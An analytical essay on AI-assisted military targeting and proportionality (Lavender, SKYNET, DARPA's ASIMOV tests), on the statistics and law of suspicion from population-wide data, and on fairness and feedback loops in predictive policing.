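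The estimate can also hide how the risk is distributed. A strike that will almost certainly kill four people has an expected toll of four, and so does one with a 10% chance of collapsing a building and killing 40. Both fall within the limit, though a commander might reasonably want to treat them differently.

Defenders of limits can reply that the limits only determine who decides, and that an officer must still weigh every strike below the limit. They are right about the law, but whether officers do this in practice depends on whether they have enough time and information, especially when software proposes targets quickly.

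### AI targeting support in recent wars

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli army system, in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups and flagged up to 37,000 of them as suspected fighters early in the war. A check of several hundred names had found that about 10% were wrong. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and the army often bombed the men at home. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

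The army denied that it uses AI to identify fighters or predict whether someone is a fighter. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must verify each target independently. It also said that its procedures require assessing military advantage and expected civilian harm individually for each target, and that it does not carry out strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

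The officers who described the limit were anonymous, but the *New York Times* also reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they complied with the law. Neither report establishes how carefully officers weighed each strike.

According to Abraham's sources, the limit rose with the target's rank but was the same for every junior fighter, whatever he was doing at the time. A limit on single strikes also does little to restrict the total harm from a long list of targets. Fifteen deaths for each of 37,000 names would be 555,000, about a quarter of Gaza's population, although the army did not attack everyone on the list and many strikes would have killed fewer people than the limit allowed.

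Misidentification worsens the balance further. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes, each of which kills one targeted man and 15 bystanders. If ten of the targeted men are not fighters, the strikes kill 90 fighters and 1,510 civilians, or nearly 17 civilians per fighter instead of 15. An officer who assumes that every target is a fighter will therefore overestimate the military advantage and underestimate the civilian harm.

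The clearest public figures for 2026 concern Maven, which helped US forces strike roughly 340 targets a day in the war with Iran. If one person spent an hour weighing each strike, the work would require only about 43 people a day on eight-hour shifts. To judge whether officers took that much care, outsiders would need to know how many proposed strikes they rejected and how the expected deaths compared with the actual ones.

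### Whether a program can do the weighing

Many critics of autonomous weapons doubt that software could ever apply this rule. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. To apply the rule, one must compare civilian harm with military advantage.
2. These are unlike goods with no common unit.
3. Nobody has agreed on a scale for converting one into the other.
4. A program can compare two things only on a scale that somebody has given it.
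5. So no program can apply the rule.

The second and third premises have wide support. Gisel quotes a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and found the rule hard to apply because it requires comparing "unlike quantities and values". Zając adds that even civilian losses are hard to compare with each other. Few people could say how many families' homes are worth one life, and an exact answer such as "seven but not eight" would seem absurd.

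An experiment by Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, shows how much depends on the scale. They gave an imaginary weapon scores for two kinds of mission. One score was for force protection, which stood for military advantage, and the other was for proportionality, where a higher score meant that firing was more acceptable. The first mission scored 15 and 4, and the second scored 8 and 10. To rank the missions, they derived weights for the two scores by three different formulas:

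| Formula | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | First mission | Second mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of each score's variation across the missions | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison of the two scores' information content | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |

The second formula favours the second mission, and the other two favour the first. The first formula's ranking switches when the weight of force protection falls below about 0.46, so that formula could easily have favoured the second mission too.

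None of the weights measures moral importance. Akay and colleagues reason that a score matters less if it varies little, so casualties should get less weight if they are high in every scenario. By that reasoning, civilian deaths would count for less in a war where every option kills many people. Even the formula that uses an expert's opinion gives proportionality a high weight because the simulation differed from the expert's forecast, not because the expert considered proportionality important. Akay and colleagues assume that the decision-maker has already done the hard part, which is building the moral judgement into the scores.

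One objection to the argument is that people have no agreed scale either. The law relies on the judgement of a reasonable military commander, and commanders apply the rule every day. If they can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without a formula, perhaps a machine can learn to do so from their decisions. This casts doubt on the fourth premise, because a trained system does not need an explicit scale.

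Good examples for training a system to weigh civilian harm against military advantage are hard to find. Gillard found it extremely hard to get details of attacks that armies regard as proportionate or disproportionate, because they are often classified, and the examples in military manuals are too extreme to be of much use. Armies could train a system on their own secret records, but Zając notes that commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of their preferred moves and to value their own troops above foreign civilians. A system trained on their decisions would probably learn these biases. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, adds that soldiers can grasp what an abstract rule requires without being able to formulate it, which machines have generally not managed. Schieman treats this as an open empirical question, and language models have made the gap between soldiers and machines harder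 to assess.

Another objection is that a weapon doesn't need to weigh anything if its limits are conservative enough. Zając proposes three ways to achieve this:

- Commanders use the weapon only where there are no civilians, for example against most aircraft and ships.
- For a strike on a particular target, a commander does the weighing a few hours ahead and sets the maximum civilian harm. The weapon estimates the harm and calls off the attack if it exceeds that maximum.
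- For common targets such as tanks, commanders set a "price tag", the maximum civilian harm for any target of that type in one sector, and revise it every few days.

The second proposal resembles what pilots do now when they carry out a strike that a general has approved. It avoids the flaw in a fixed limit because the maximum depends on the target. The third is more controversial. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objects that price tags trivialise the decision by reducing it to a matter of quantity. Zając replies that soldiers in combat already reason this crudely, and that a price tag is a cautious estimate because it can leave out any extra value a tank has in a particular battle.

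That reply works only if the tank has at least its usual military value. A tank that has been abandoned, or whose crew is about to surrender, may have almost no value, so even one civilian death could be excessive. Zając accepts that weapons would make such mistakes and wants commanders to allow for them when they set the limits on civilian deaths. Commanders could do this by setting the limit at zero wherever many tanks have been abandoned, though the weapons would then fail to attack some working tanks.

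These proposals show that an autonomous weapon can comply with the rule in many situations, but in each of them a person has either weighed the harm against the advantage or made that unnecessary. The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Software can carry out a person's judgement about what is excessive, as long as that judgement is recent and the situation has not changed.

Supporters of automation also point to consistency. A program applies the same standard in the last hour of a battle as in the first, and it does not lower its estimate of civilian deaths out of a desire to strike. Consistency is an advantage in estimating harm, but it is an advantage in weighing that harm only if the standard is right, because a program with a bad standard would repeat the error in thousands of attacks. Consistency alone does not show that a standard is right, since all three of Akay and colleagues'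 formulas are perfectly consistent and still disagree.

### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical readiness

The American military research agency DARPA is funding a programme called ASIMOV to find out whether tests can measure how well autonomous weapons follow ethical norms. ASIMOV does not build weapons or write their software. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations to develop measures of how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to handle it. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the goal "wildly aspirational" and said nobody knew whether it was possible.

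Arkin is now working on this problem with the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, one of the seven contractors. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a scale on which 0 means that a planned use of a weapon is illegal, 1 means that it only just complies with the law, and higher numbers mean that it exceeds that minimum by more. Letters mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as deliberately accepting disadvantages to reduce civilian harm. The paper illustrates the method with the convoy, the hospital and the taxi from 2009 but reports no test results.

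The paper describes proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective requires, which is closer to the rule for self-defence than to the rule for attacks. A strike can use the least force that will destroy a target and still kill far too many civilians for what it achieves. A test based on this description could therefore approve unlawful attacks.

Kitware, another ASIMOV contractor, has helped produce test results with DARPA funding. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) break five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 things that a simulator can record. They tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 variations of a scene. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in easy scenes. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody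 should use it where civilians are likely to be present. The finding is useful because the drone's high success rate would have hidden this fault.

Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone's score is the difficulty of the easiest check it passed. In one worked example, the checks have difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. A drone that passes all three scores 30, with a confidence of 100%. If it fails the easiest one, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67%. Diller and colleagues report both numbers so that failures remain visible, but a buyer who compared only the scores would prefer the drone that failed a check.

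The bystander check also tests something simpler than proportionality. A drone that never marked a target near civilians would pass every time, although the law permits some attacks that endanger them. A failure is still a good reason to keep a drone away from civilians, but the check cannot show that a drone can judge when an attack is worth the harm.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial language models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations, and found critical gaps. Such prompts can test a model's knowledge of the rules. Testing how it weighs civilian harm against military advantage would require cases in which experts agree on how much harm is excessive, and there are few of those outside the extremes.

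## Suspicion drawn from data about whole populations

Investigators traditionally start with an event, such as a robbery or a tip, and work towards a suspect. Data analysis systems can instead search the records of a whole population for people who resemble known offenders. Courts developed the law on suspicion mainly for the first kind of investigation, and it is hard to apply to the second.

### Suspicion and risk scores

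Individual suspicion is a belief, based on facts about a particular person, that the person is involved in a crime. American law has two main levels. Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that an officer can state, and it permits a brief stop. Probable cause requires stronger grounds and permits an arrest or a full search. European human rights law, by contrast, uses "reasonable suspicion" for the standard that an arrest must meet.

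American courts have not tied these levels to percentages. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car carrying Pringle and two other men, none of whom would say whose it was. The US Supreme Court held that the police had probable cause to arrest Pringle, and said that probable cause cannot be expressed as a percentage. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a bar for drugs also searched its customers. The court held that being in the bar was not enough to justify this, because the grounds for a search must concern the person searched. In *Pringle*, the court said the cases differed because people sharing a small car are more likely to be acting together than strangers in a bar.

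A risk score is a number that a program calculates from a person's records, usually by comparing them with the records of people already known to be involved in crime. If a program gives a man 87 out of 100 because he is 22, has moved house twice and often travels at night, the score shows only that he resembles those people. An officer who sees a man trying the doors of parked cars at three in the morning has evidence of what that man himself did. A score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of guilt unless somebody has checked that about 87% of people with that score turned out to be guilty.

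### Why most flagged people are innocent

The base rate is the share of a population that has the property being looked for. When it is very low, even an accurate program flags mostly innocent people. Imagine a country of 50 million where the police are looking for 500. A program finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

| | Sought people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| In the population | 500 | 49,999,500 |
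| Flagged | 450 | about 50,000 |

The program leaves 99.9% of innocent people alone, but only 450 of the about 50,450 people it flags, or 0.9%, are among those sought. Someone who confuses the two figures could easily conclude that a flagged person is almost certainly guilty.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of sought people flagged / share of others flagged)

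The odds before the flag are 1 to 99,999. The fraction is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, so the odds after the flag are about 1 to 111. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds started so low that they remain low even when multiplied by 900. For half of the flagged people to be sought, the program could flag only about one in 111,000 innocent people.

A second check can change this dramatically if it is independent, meaning that innocent people who failed the first check are no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. Each second check below confirms 90% of the sought people who reach it:

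| Second check | Sought people left | Others left | Share who are sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 50,000 | 0.9% |
| Independent, wrongly confirms 1% | 405 | 500 | 45% |
| Uses the same records, wrongly confirms 50% | 405 | 25,000 | 1.6% |

A third check as good as the independent one would raise the share to nearly 99%, but by then the police would have missed about 135 of the 500 people. Two programs that read the same phone records are unlikely to be independent, because whatever leads one to flag an innocent person will often lead the other to do the same. An analyst who looks only at the data behind the flag is unlikely to be an independent check for the same reason.

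### SKYNET

The clearest public example of such a search comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States. Its presentation *SKYNET* (2012), which Edward Snowden leaked, describes a program for finding couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's leaders. The program used metadata, which records details such as when and where a phone was used but not what anyone said. It covered about 55 million phone identifiers that the agency had seen in Pakistan and that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

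The NSA used these records to calculate 80 features of each phone's use and travel. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015), the program looked for behaviour such as travelling from Peshawar to Lahore, frequently changing SIM cards or handsets, and only receiving calls.

The analysts first averaged the features of known couriers and searched for phones close to that average. Even at a setting that missed half the couriers, this wrongly flagged at least 20% of other phones. They then used a random forest, which trains many decision trees on different parts of the data and combines their predictions.

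The analysts had only seven known courier phones. For each one, they trained the program on the other six and on ordinary Pakistani phones, then tested whether it could find the one left out. They used 100,000 randomly chosen phones for comparison and assumed that none belonged to a target. The program wrongly flagged 0.18% of these, again while missing half the couriers. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and the false positive rate fell to 0.008%.

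Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that even a rate as small as 0.18% would flag about 99,000 of 55 million phones. The lower rate would still flag 4,400. If there were 100 couriers in all, the program would find 50 of them among about 4,450 flagged phones, or roughly one in 90.

The rates are also uncertain. With seven known cases, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points, and 0.008% of the comparison phones is just eight. The analysts had also kept only those additional numbers that showed "interesting" travel patterns, so the program was partly learning what they already believed about couriers. The statistician Patrick Ball called random forests a good method but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate, as reported in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing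 thousands of innocent people?*

When the NSA ran the program on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring ones were already under surveillance, far more than the 0.64 expected by chance. But a surveillance target is not necessarily a courier, and the result gives little information about the other 479 phones.

The top-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The NSA listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He already had a terrorism watch list number, so he was under suspicion before SKYNET scored the phone. A journalist's meetings with al-Qaeda leaders could explain both the watch list entry and the score, so an analyst who took the entry as independent confirmation of the score may be mistaken.

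Commentators disagree about whether SKYNET led to anyone's death. American forces used metadata to find drone targets, and the former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Critics inferred that the program's errors could have killed thousands of innocent people. The security researcher Jim Treinen replied in SC Magazine that such a program more likely had an advisory role, with analysts making the final decisions. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also says the program is unlikely to have selected targets by itself.

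The slides support the more cautious view, since they describe preliminary results and propose no strikes. But the NSA declined to explain how it used the output, and an advisory score can still do harm if analysts give it too much weight.

### The European judgment on passenger data

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking records to a passenger information unit in each country. The records include itineraries, contact details, and payment and baggage information. To fight terrorism and serious crime, software checks every passenger on flights into and out of the EU against databases and against criteria meant to pick out suspicious travel. A European court has set rules for how this population-wide search must work.

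A Belgian human rights group challenged its country's version of this law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, upheld the directive, but only on a restrictive reading. Besides limits on purpose and storage, the ruling contains what amounts to a design specification:

| Legal requirement | Consequence for the system |
|---|---|
| Officials fix the criteria in advance | the software may not change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review |
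| The criteria target people who might reasonably be suspected | they must include facts that count in a passenger's favour as well as against |
| A person reviews every match | the unit may not pass a match to the police if the review finds no basis for reasonable suspicion |
| No serious decision rests on the automated result alone | the reviewer's conclusion takes priority over the software's |
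| Passengers can challenge the result | the unit must keep records, and a court must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work |

Designers could regiment parts of this by denying the software permission to edit its criteria and by blocking the transfer of any match that nobody has reviewed. They can't regiment the quality of the review, because a program can record that an official clicked "confirmed" but not whether the official thought about the case.

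In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people identified by the software were incorrect matches, which gave the Court of Justice of the European Union good evidence that review was necessary. The court did not consider the system useless, because the software had also identified passengers who did present a risk. But it held that the system's suitability depends essentially on the human check. The true error rate may be higher than five in six, since reviewers can also wrongly confirm a match.

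The scope of the bar on self-learning systems is unclear. Read narrowly, it covers only software that changes its own criteria during use, which would exclude a random forest like SKYNET's because, once trained, it stays the same until somebody retrains it. But the court also reasoned that it may be impossible to find out why an opaque program produced a match, leaving both the reviewer and the passenger unable to contest it. That reason applies equally to a program that has stopped learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* likewise describes the ruling as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. A safer design would use machine learning only to suggest patterns, which officials would examine and write down as a few readable rules.

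### What has happened since the judgment

Governments were slow to adapt after the court restricted the screening of flights within the EU. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* quotes a 2022 note in which the Czech presidency of the EU Council saw "strong operational reasons" to keep screening them. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that in November 2022 members of the European Parliament worried that countries were trying to circumvent the ruling.

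Belgium changed its law the most, because the case had come from there. The Belgian Constitutional Court's *Judgment 131/2023* (2023) struck down parts of the law, including intelligence services' use of the data to monitor activities unrelated to terrorism or serious crime. The judgment also repeated the bar on self-learning systems and required officials to review each match within 24 hours. A bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives then proposed replacing the provisions the court had struck down.

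Elsewhere there was still a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" in March 2025, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). The board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, also reads the judgment strictly, as requiring that the facts used to target travellers be able to support reasonable suspicion both before the software runs and after an official has reviewed the match. Criteria whose matches are mostly wrong would be hard to justify under that test. The board reissued the statement in July 2026 with one edited footnote, so its assessment of the countries still dates from 2025.

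According to the Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, German authorities processed data on about 153 million passengers in 2024 and found 207,409 matches in police databases, of which about 90,000, fewer than half, remained after review. Heise online's *BKA* reports 1,525 arrests, or about one for every 100,000 passengers, which happens to be the base rate in the example of the 500 sought people. The other confirmed matches were not necessarily mistakes, because police alerts can have aims other than arrest.

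### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiles

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from personal data. The Act's introductory text gives nationality, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics that are not enough on their own.

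The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on fines since August 2025. Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides how far fines apply to its own public bodies, including the police.

The word "solely" limits the ban. Software may still help an official assess whether someone is involved in a crime if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if a customs officer finds detonators in a man's luggage, police could use software to analyse his contacts, but they could not have used it to pick him out beforehand because of his age, debts and nationality. A department might try to escape the ban by adding one weak fact to a profile, so courts will have to decide how much such a fact must contribute to the assessment.

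The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, such as which streets are likely to have burglaries, unless they amount to profiling individuals. Programs that only apply rules written by people do not count as AI under the Act. A passenger screening system that follows the court's judgment closely may therefore fall outside the Act, though the judgment still applies to it.

The largest gap is that the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European intelligence service could run a program like SKYNET without breaching the ban. If the police then used the same program to investigate ordinary crime, the Act would apply to that use. The exclusion reflects the EU treaties, which leave national security to each country. Other law, such as national constitutions and the law of war, still binds these agencies. But the exclusion means the ban does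 not apply in settings where a false match can lead to someone's death.

### Whether a score can justify action against a person

Some critics hold that a score can never justify action against anyone, however high it is. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The state may act against someone only for a reason that concerns that person.
2. A score is based on what has been true of other people with similar records.
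3. What is true of similar people is not a reason that concerns this person.
4. So a score alone can never justify action against a person.

One reply is that all evidence is probabilistic. A court believes an eyewitness partly because people in that position are usually right, and the weight of a DNA match depends on how many other people would match. Just Security applies this reasoning to SKYNET and sees no particular reason in the law of war to treat its output as inherently different from an informant's tip, which can also be wrong. If the third step were correct, it would exclude much of the evidence courts accept every day.

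Critics can answer with a well-known puzzle. A film shows 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attacking a guard while one stands aside, but nobody can tell from it which one. The probability that any given prisoner took part is 99%, higher than for many eyewitness identifications, yet few people would convict a prisoner on that basis. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence must be causally connected to what the accused did. The 99% figure lacks that connection because it would be the same for the prisoner who stood aside, whereas a witness names a man because she saw him.

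There is also a practical reason for this requirement. If belonging to a suspicious group is enough for punishment, the prisoner who stood aside gained nothing by obeying the law. Just Security makes a related point about drones: the law of war should let civilians know what conduct puts them in danger, which they cannot know if the danger comes from secret patterns in phone records.

The causal requirement is more convincing than the original third step, but it does not exclude every score. Changing SIM cards to avoid surveillance may well be a trace of a crime, because couriers do it as part of their work, whereas a person's age or neighbourhood is not. The European judgment similarly allows criteria based on how people prepare for and make a journey, but not on race or religion. A score built from such conduct can contribute to individual suspicion. On this view, SKYNET's main weakness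 was that many innocent people, including journalists, leave the same traces.

Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, objects on different grounds. Decisions to watch, detain or kill a suspect require an explanation, so nobody should delegate them to an opaque program. If officials already know which facts would justify the decision, they do not need machine learning to make it. This argument is persuasive for the decision itself, but a program could still help officials find the few people among millions for whom those facts are worth checking.

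That division of labour fails if someone later presents the score as something else. In the United States, police jailed a man named Reid after facial recognition software wrongly matched him. In *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines*, Malik (2023) notes that the police had obtained the arrest warrant by claiming that a "credible source" had identified him. A judge who doesn't know that the source is software cannot ask about its error rate or what else connects the suspect to the crime.

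### How much confidence each action needs

A flag that is too weak for an arrest may still be a good reason to look at a file. One way to compare actions is to weigh the benefit of acting against a sought person, B, against the harm of acting against an innocent one, H. If p is the probability that the person is sought, acting does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (H + B)

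The table sets B at 1,000 and uses invented values for H:

| Action | Harm to an innocent person | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| A second look at the records | 1 | 0.1% |
| A search | 50 | 4.8% |
| Detention | 1,000 | 50% |
| A strike | 100,000 | 99% |

In the example of the 500 sought people, someone flagged once had a 0.9% probability of being one of them, which is enough only for a second look. Reviewing the 50,450 files would be feasible, since at ten minutes each it would take about 8,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. An independent check raised the probability to 45%, which is enough for a search but not for detention.

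The formula has a serious flaw, because officials who fear an attack can set B as high as they like. If they set it at 100,000 to prevent a major attack, the threshold for detention falls to about 1%, and they could detain 99 innocent people for every attacker. Legal standards of suspicion guard against this by requiring facts about the individual, however high the stakes. The calculation is therefore more useful for ruling actions out than for authorising them. A 45% probability justifies a search only if the independent check has also produced specific facts that an officer could explain to a judge.

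A score used to justify a strike may also measure the wrong thing. Just Security points out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Even a system that identified couriers perfectly would not show whether a courier was taking a direct part in hostilities. When Just Security wrote about SKYNET, the American military manual rejected the treaty's presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. A 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, but it still does not set a percentage for how certain they must be.

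The Israeli system Lavender shows how a high accuracy rate can mislead. If about 90% of its names were correct, as Abraham's sources said, that would be enough on the invented scale to detain someone but far too low to kill him. If officers mainly confirmed that the target was male, which the army disputes, that check could not have caught the most likely error, listing a man who was not a fighter.

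## Equal treatment in predictive policing

Equal treatment means that police must not disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion. The longest-running dispute about building this norm into software concerns predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. A program can be accurate overall and still flag innocent people in one ethnic group twice as often as in another.

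### Predicting places and predicting people

| | Place-based | Person-based |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | times, locations and types of past crimes | a person's age, arrests and links to other suspects or victims |
| What comes out | a map of small areas with the highest predicted crime | a score or a ranked list of names |
| What officers do | patrol those areas between emergency calls | visit, watch or stop the person, or offer help |

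The best-known place-based program was PredPol, which Los Angeles and other American cities used. It treats crimes like earthquakes, in that each one makes others nearby more likely for a while. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in an area at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over past crimes at times tᵢ. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.05 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary yesterday raises the predicted rate to about 0.077, while one a month ago adds less than 0.002.

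Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as either victim or attacker. Officers visited some of them to warn them and offer social services.

### Legal definitions and statistical measures

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as a program would if it added points to a person's risk score for being Black. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can show that it is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Adding points for living in a certain postcode could qualify if most residents are Black. British and EU law recognise both. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional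 discrimination.

A programmer can't compute either kind directly from its definition. Statisticians have therefore proposed measures that can be compared between groups:

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | share of the group who go on to offend |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of flagged people who go on to offend |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of non-offenders whom the program flags |
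| False negative rate (FNR) | share of offenders whom the program misses |

Ideally the last three would be the same for every group. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this is generally impossible when base rates differ, because one equation links them:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting the people flagged. The program correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the share of non-offenders, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate.

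Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 3,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 600 (20%) | 300 (10%) |
| Offenders flagged | 420 | 210 |
| Non-offenders flagged | 280 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 280 / 2,400 = 11.7% | 140 / 2,700 = 5.2% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to receive one. The designer can equalise the false positive rates only by making something else unequal:

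| Kept equal | Unequal (group A, group B) |
|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | FPR: 11.7%, 5.2% |
| PPV and FPR, at 5.2% | FNR: 69%, 30% |
| FNR and FPR, at 11.7% | PPV: 60%, 40% |

The second option misses most offenders in group A, whose victims may well belong to the same group. The third flags another 175 innocent people in group B without helping anybody in group A.

This conflict became public in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as high-risk but only 23% of white ones. According to a later version of Chouldechova's paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the company behind COMPAS replied that the program satisfied predictive parity, meaning equal PPV. The company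 had a point too. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, and putting the figures into the equation gives nearly equal PPVs of about 62% and 59%.

A designer therefore has to choose which kind of equality to keep, and the choice should depend on what happens to the people flagged. If police search them, the false positive rate should take priority because it measures the burden on innocent people. If officers offer protection to likely victims, the false negative rate matters more because the people the program misses lose out.

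All these calculations assume that police records show who offended, but the records mostly show whom the police caught, which depends partly on where officers were looking.

### How patrols produce the records that direct patrols

Ensign and colleagues distinguish incidents that residents report from incidents that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover crime only where they go. If a program sends them to an area because of the area's past crime records, what they discover there is added to those records, which leads the program to send them back.

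The researchers model this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day they draw a ball, put it back and send the only officer to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The proportion of each colour in the urn represents the program's estimate of that area's share of crime.

Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the urn may never settle near an equal split. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split between the areas is equally likely, so chance in the early draws can produce a large, lasting difference.

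In the urn model, if the crime rates are 10% and 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the second area, although dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send only 52.4% there. At first, equal patrols produce about 52.4% of new records in the second area. Once patrols follow that split, 54.8% of new records come from the second area, because it has both more crime and more patrols. Each time the program updates, it counts the same small difference in crime again.

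Kristian Lum and William Isaac had shown the effect in a 2016 simulation. They ran PredPol's algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the areas it targeted with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. The algorithm repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

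Ensign and colleagues took the starting values for their urn model from the same data. The Oakland area with the most drug records had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7, but the estimated numbers of drug incidents were 3.69 and 2.36 a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to drug use would have spent 61% of their time in the first area. In 1,000 simulated runs of the model, the share of time they spent there moved towards 100%.

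Reports from residents weaken the loop because they do not depend on patrols. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, the first area's share in the researchers' equation is about 66% instead of 100%. This matters for judging PredPol because police mostly learn of burglaries from victims but discover drug offences themselves. The Oakland simulation is therefore strong evidence against forecasting drug crime and weaker evidence against forecasting burglary.

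The proposed correction is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, the program ignores 90% of what they discover in the first and 10% of what they discover in the second. If crime rates are equal, both areas then contribute equally to the data. The program still uses reported incidents. The correction requires no access to the program's internal workings. In simulated PredPol patrols, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the correct split.

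Discarding records by patrol time assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they patrol and that residents everywhere report it equally reliably. In the London borough of Southwark, police stopped and searched Black people 3.3 times as often as white people in the year to March 2021, according to Amnesty International UK. If part of that gap reflects officers' suspicions rather than differences in crime, officers will discover more offences among Black residents even when patrols are equal. Discarding records would not remove this bias.

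Police without predictive software also return to places with many recorded crimes, a practice called hot spots policing. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar and Waters (2026) simulated both methods in Baltimore and found feedback loops in both. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate in the short term but amplified bias faster. A fair comparison therefore has to include what officers would do without the software and run long enough to show each method's long-term effects.

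### Trials and evaluations

The strongest evidence that forecasts reduce crime comes from Los Angeles, where Mohler, Short and colleagues tested PredPol's algorithm in three police divisions (*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, 2015). Officers patrolled areas picked by the algorithm on randomly chosen days and areas picked by human analysts on the others, without knowing which had picked them. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluations, using the algorithm's picks instead of the analysts' reduced burglary and vehicle crime by an average of 7.4% per 1,000 minutes of patrol.

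The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that some of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol. This makes independent results more valuable, though it does not invalidate a randomised trial. In a 2012 trial by the research organisation RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, three districts used forecasts and three did not. The trial found no statistically significant drop in property crime. However, the districts applied the forecasts differently and had few crimes to compare, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

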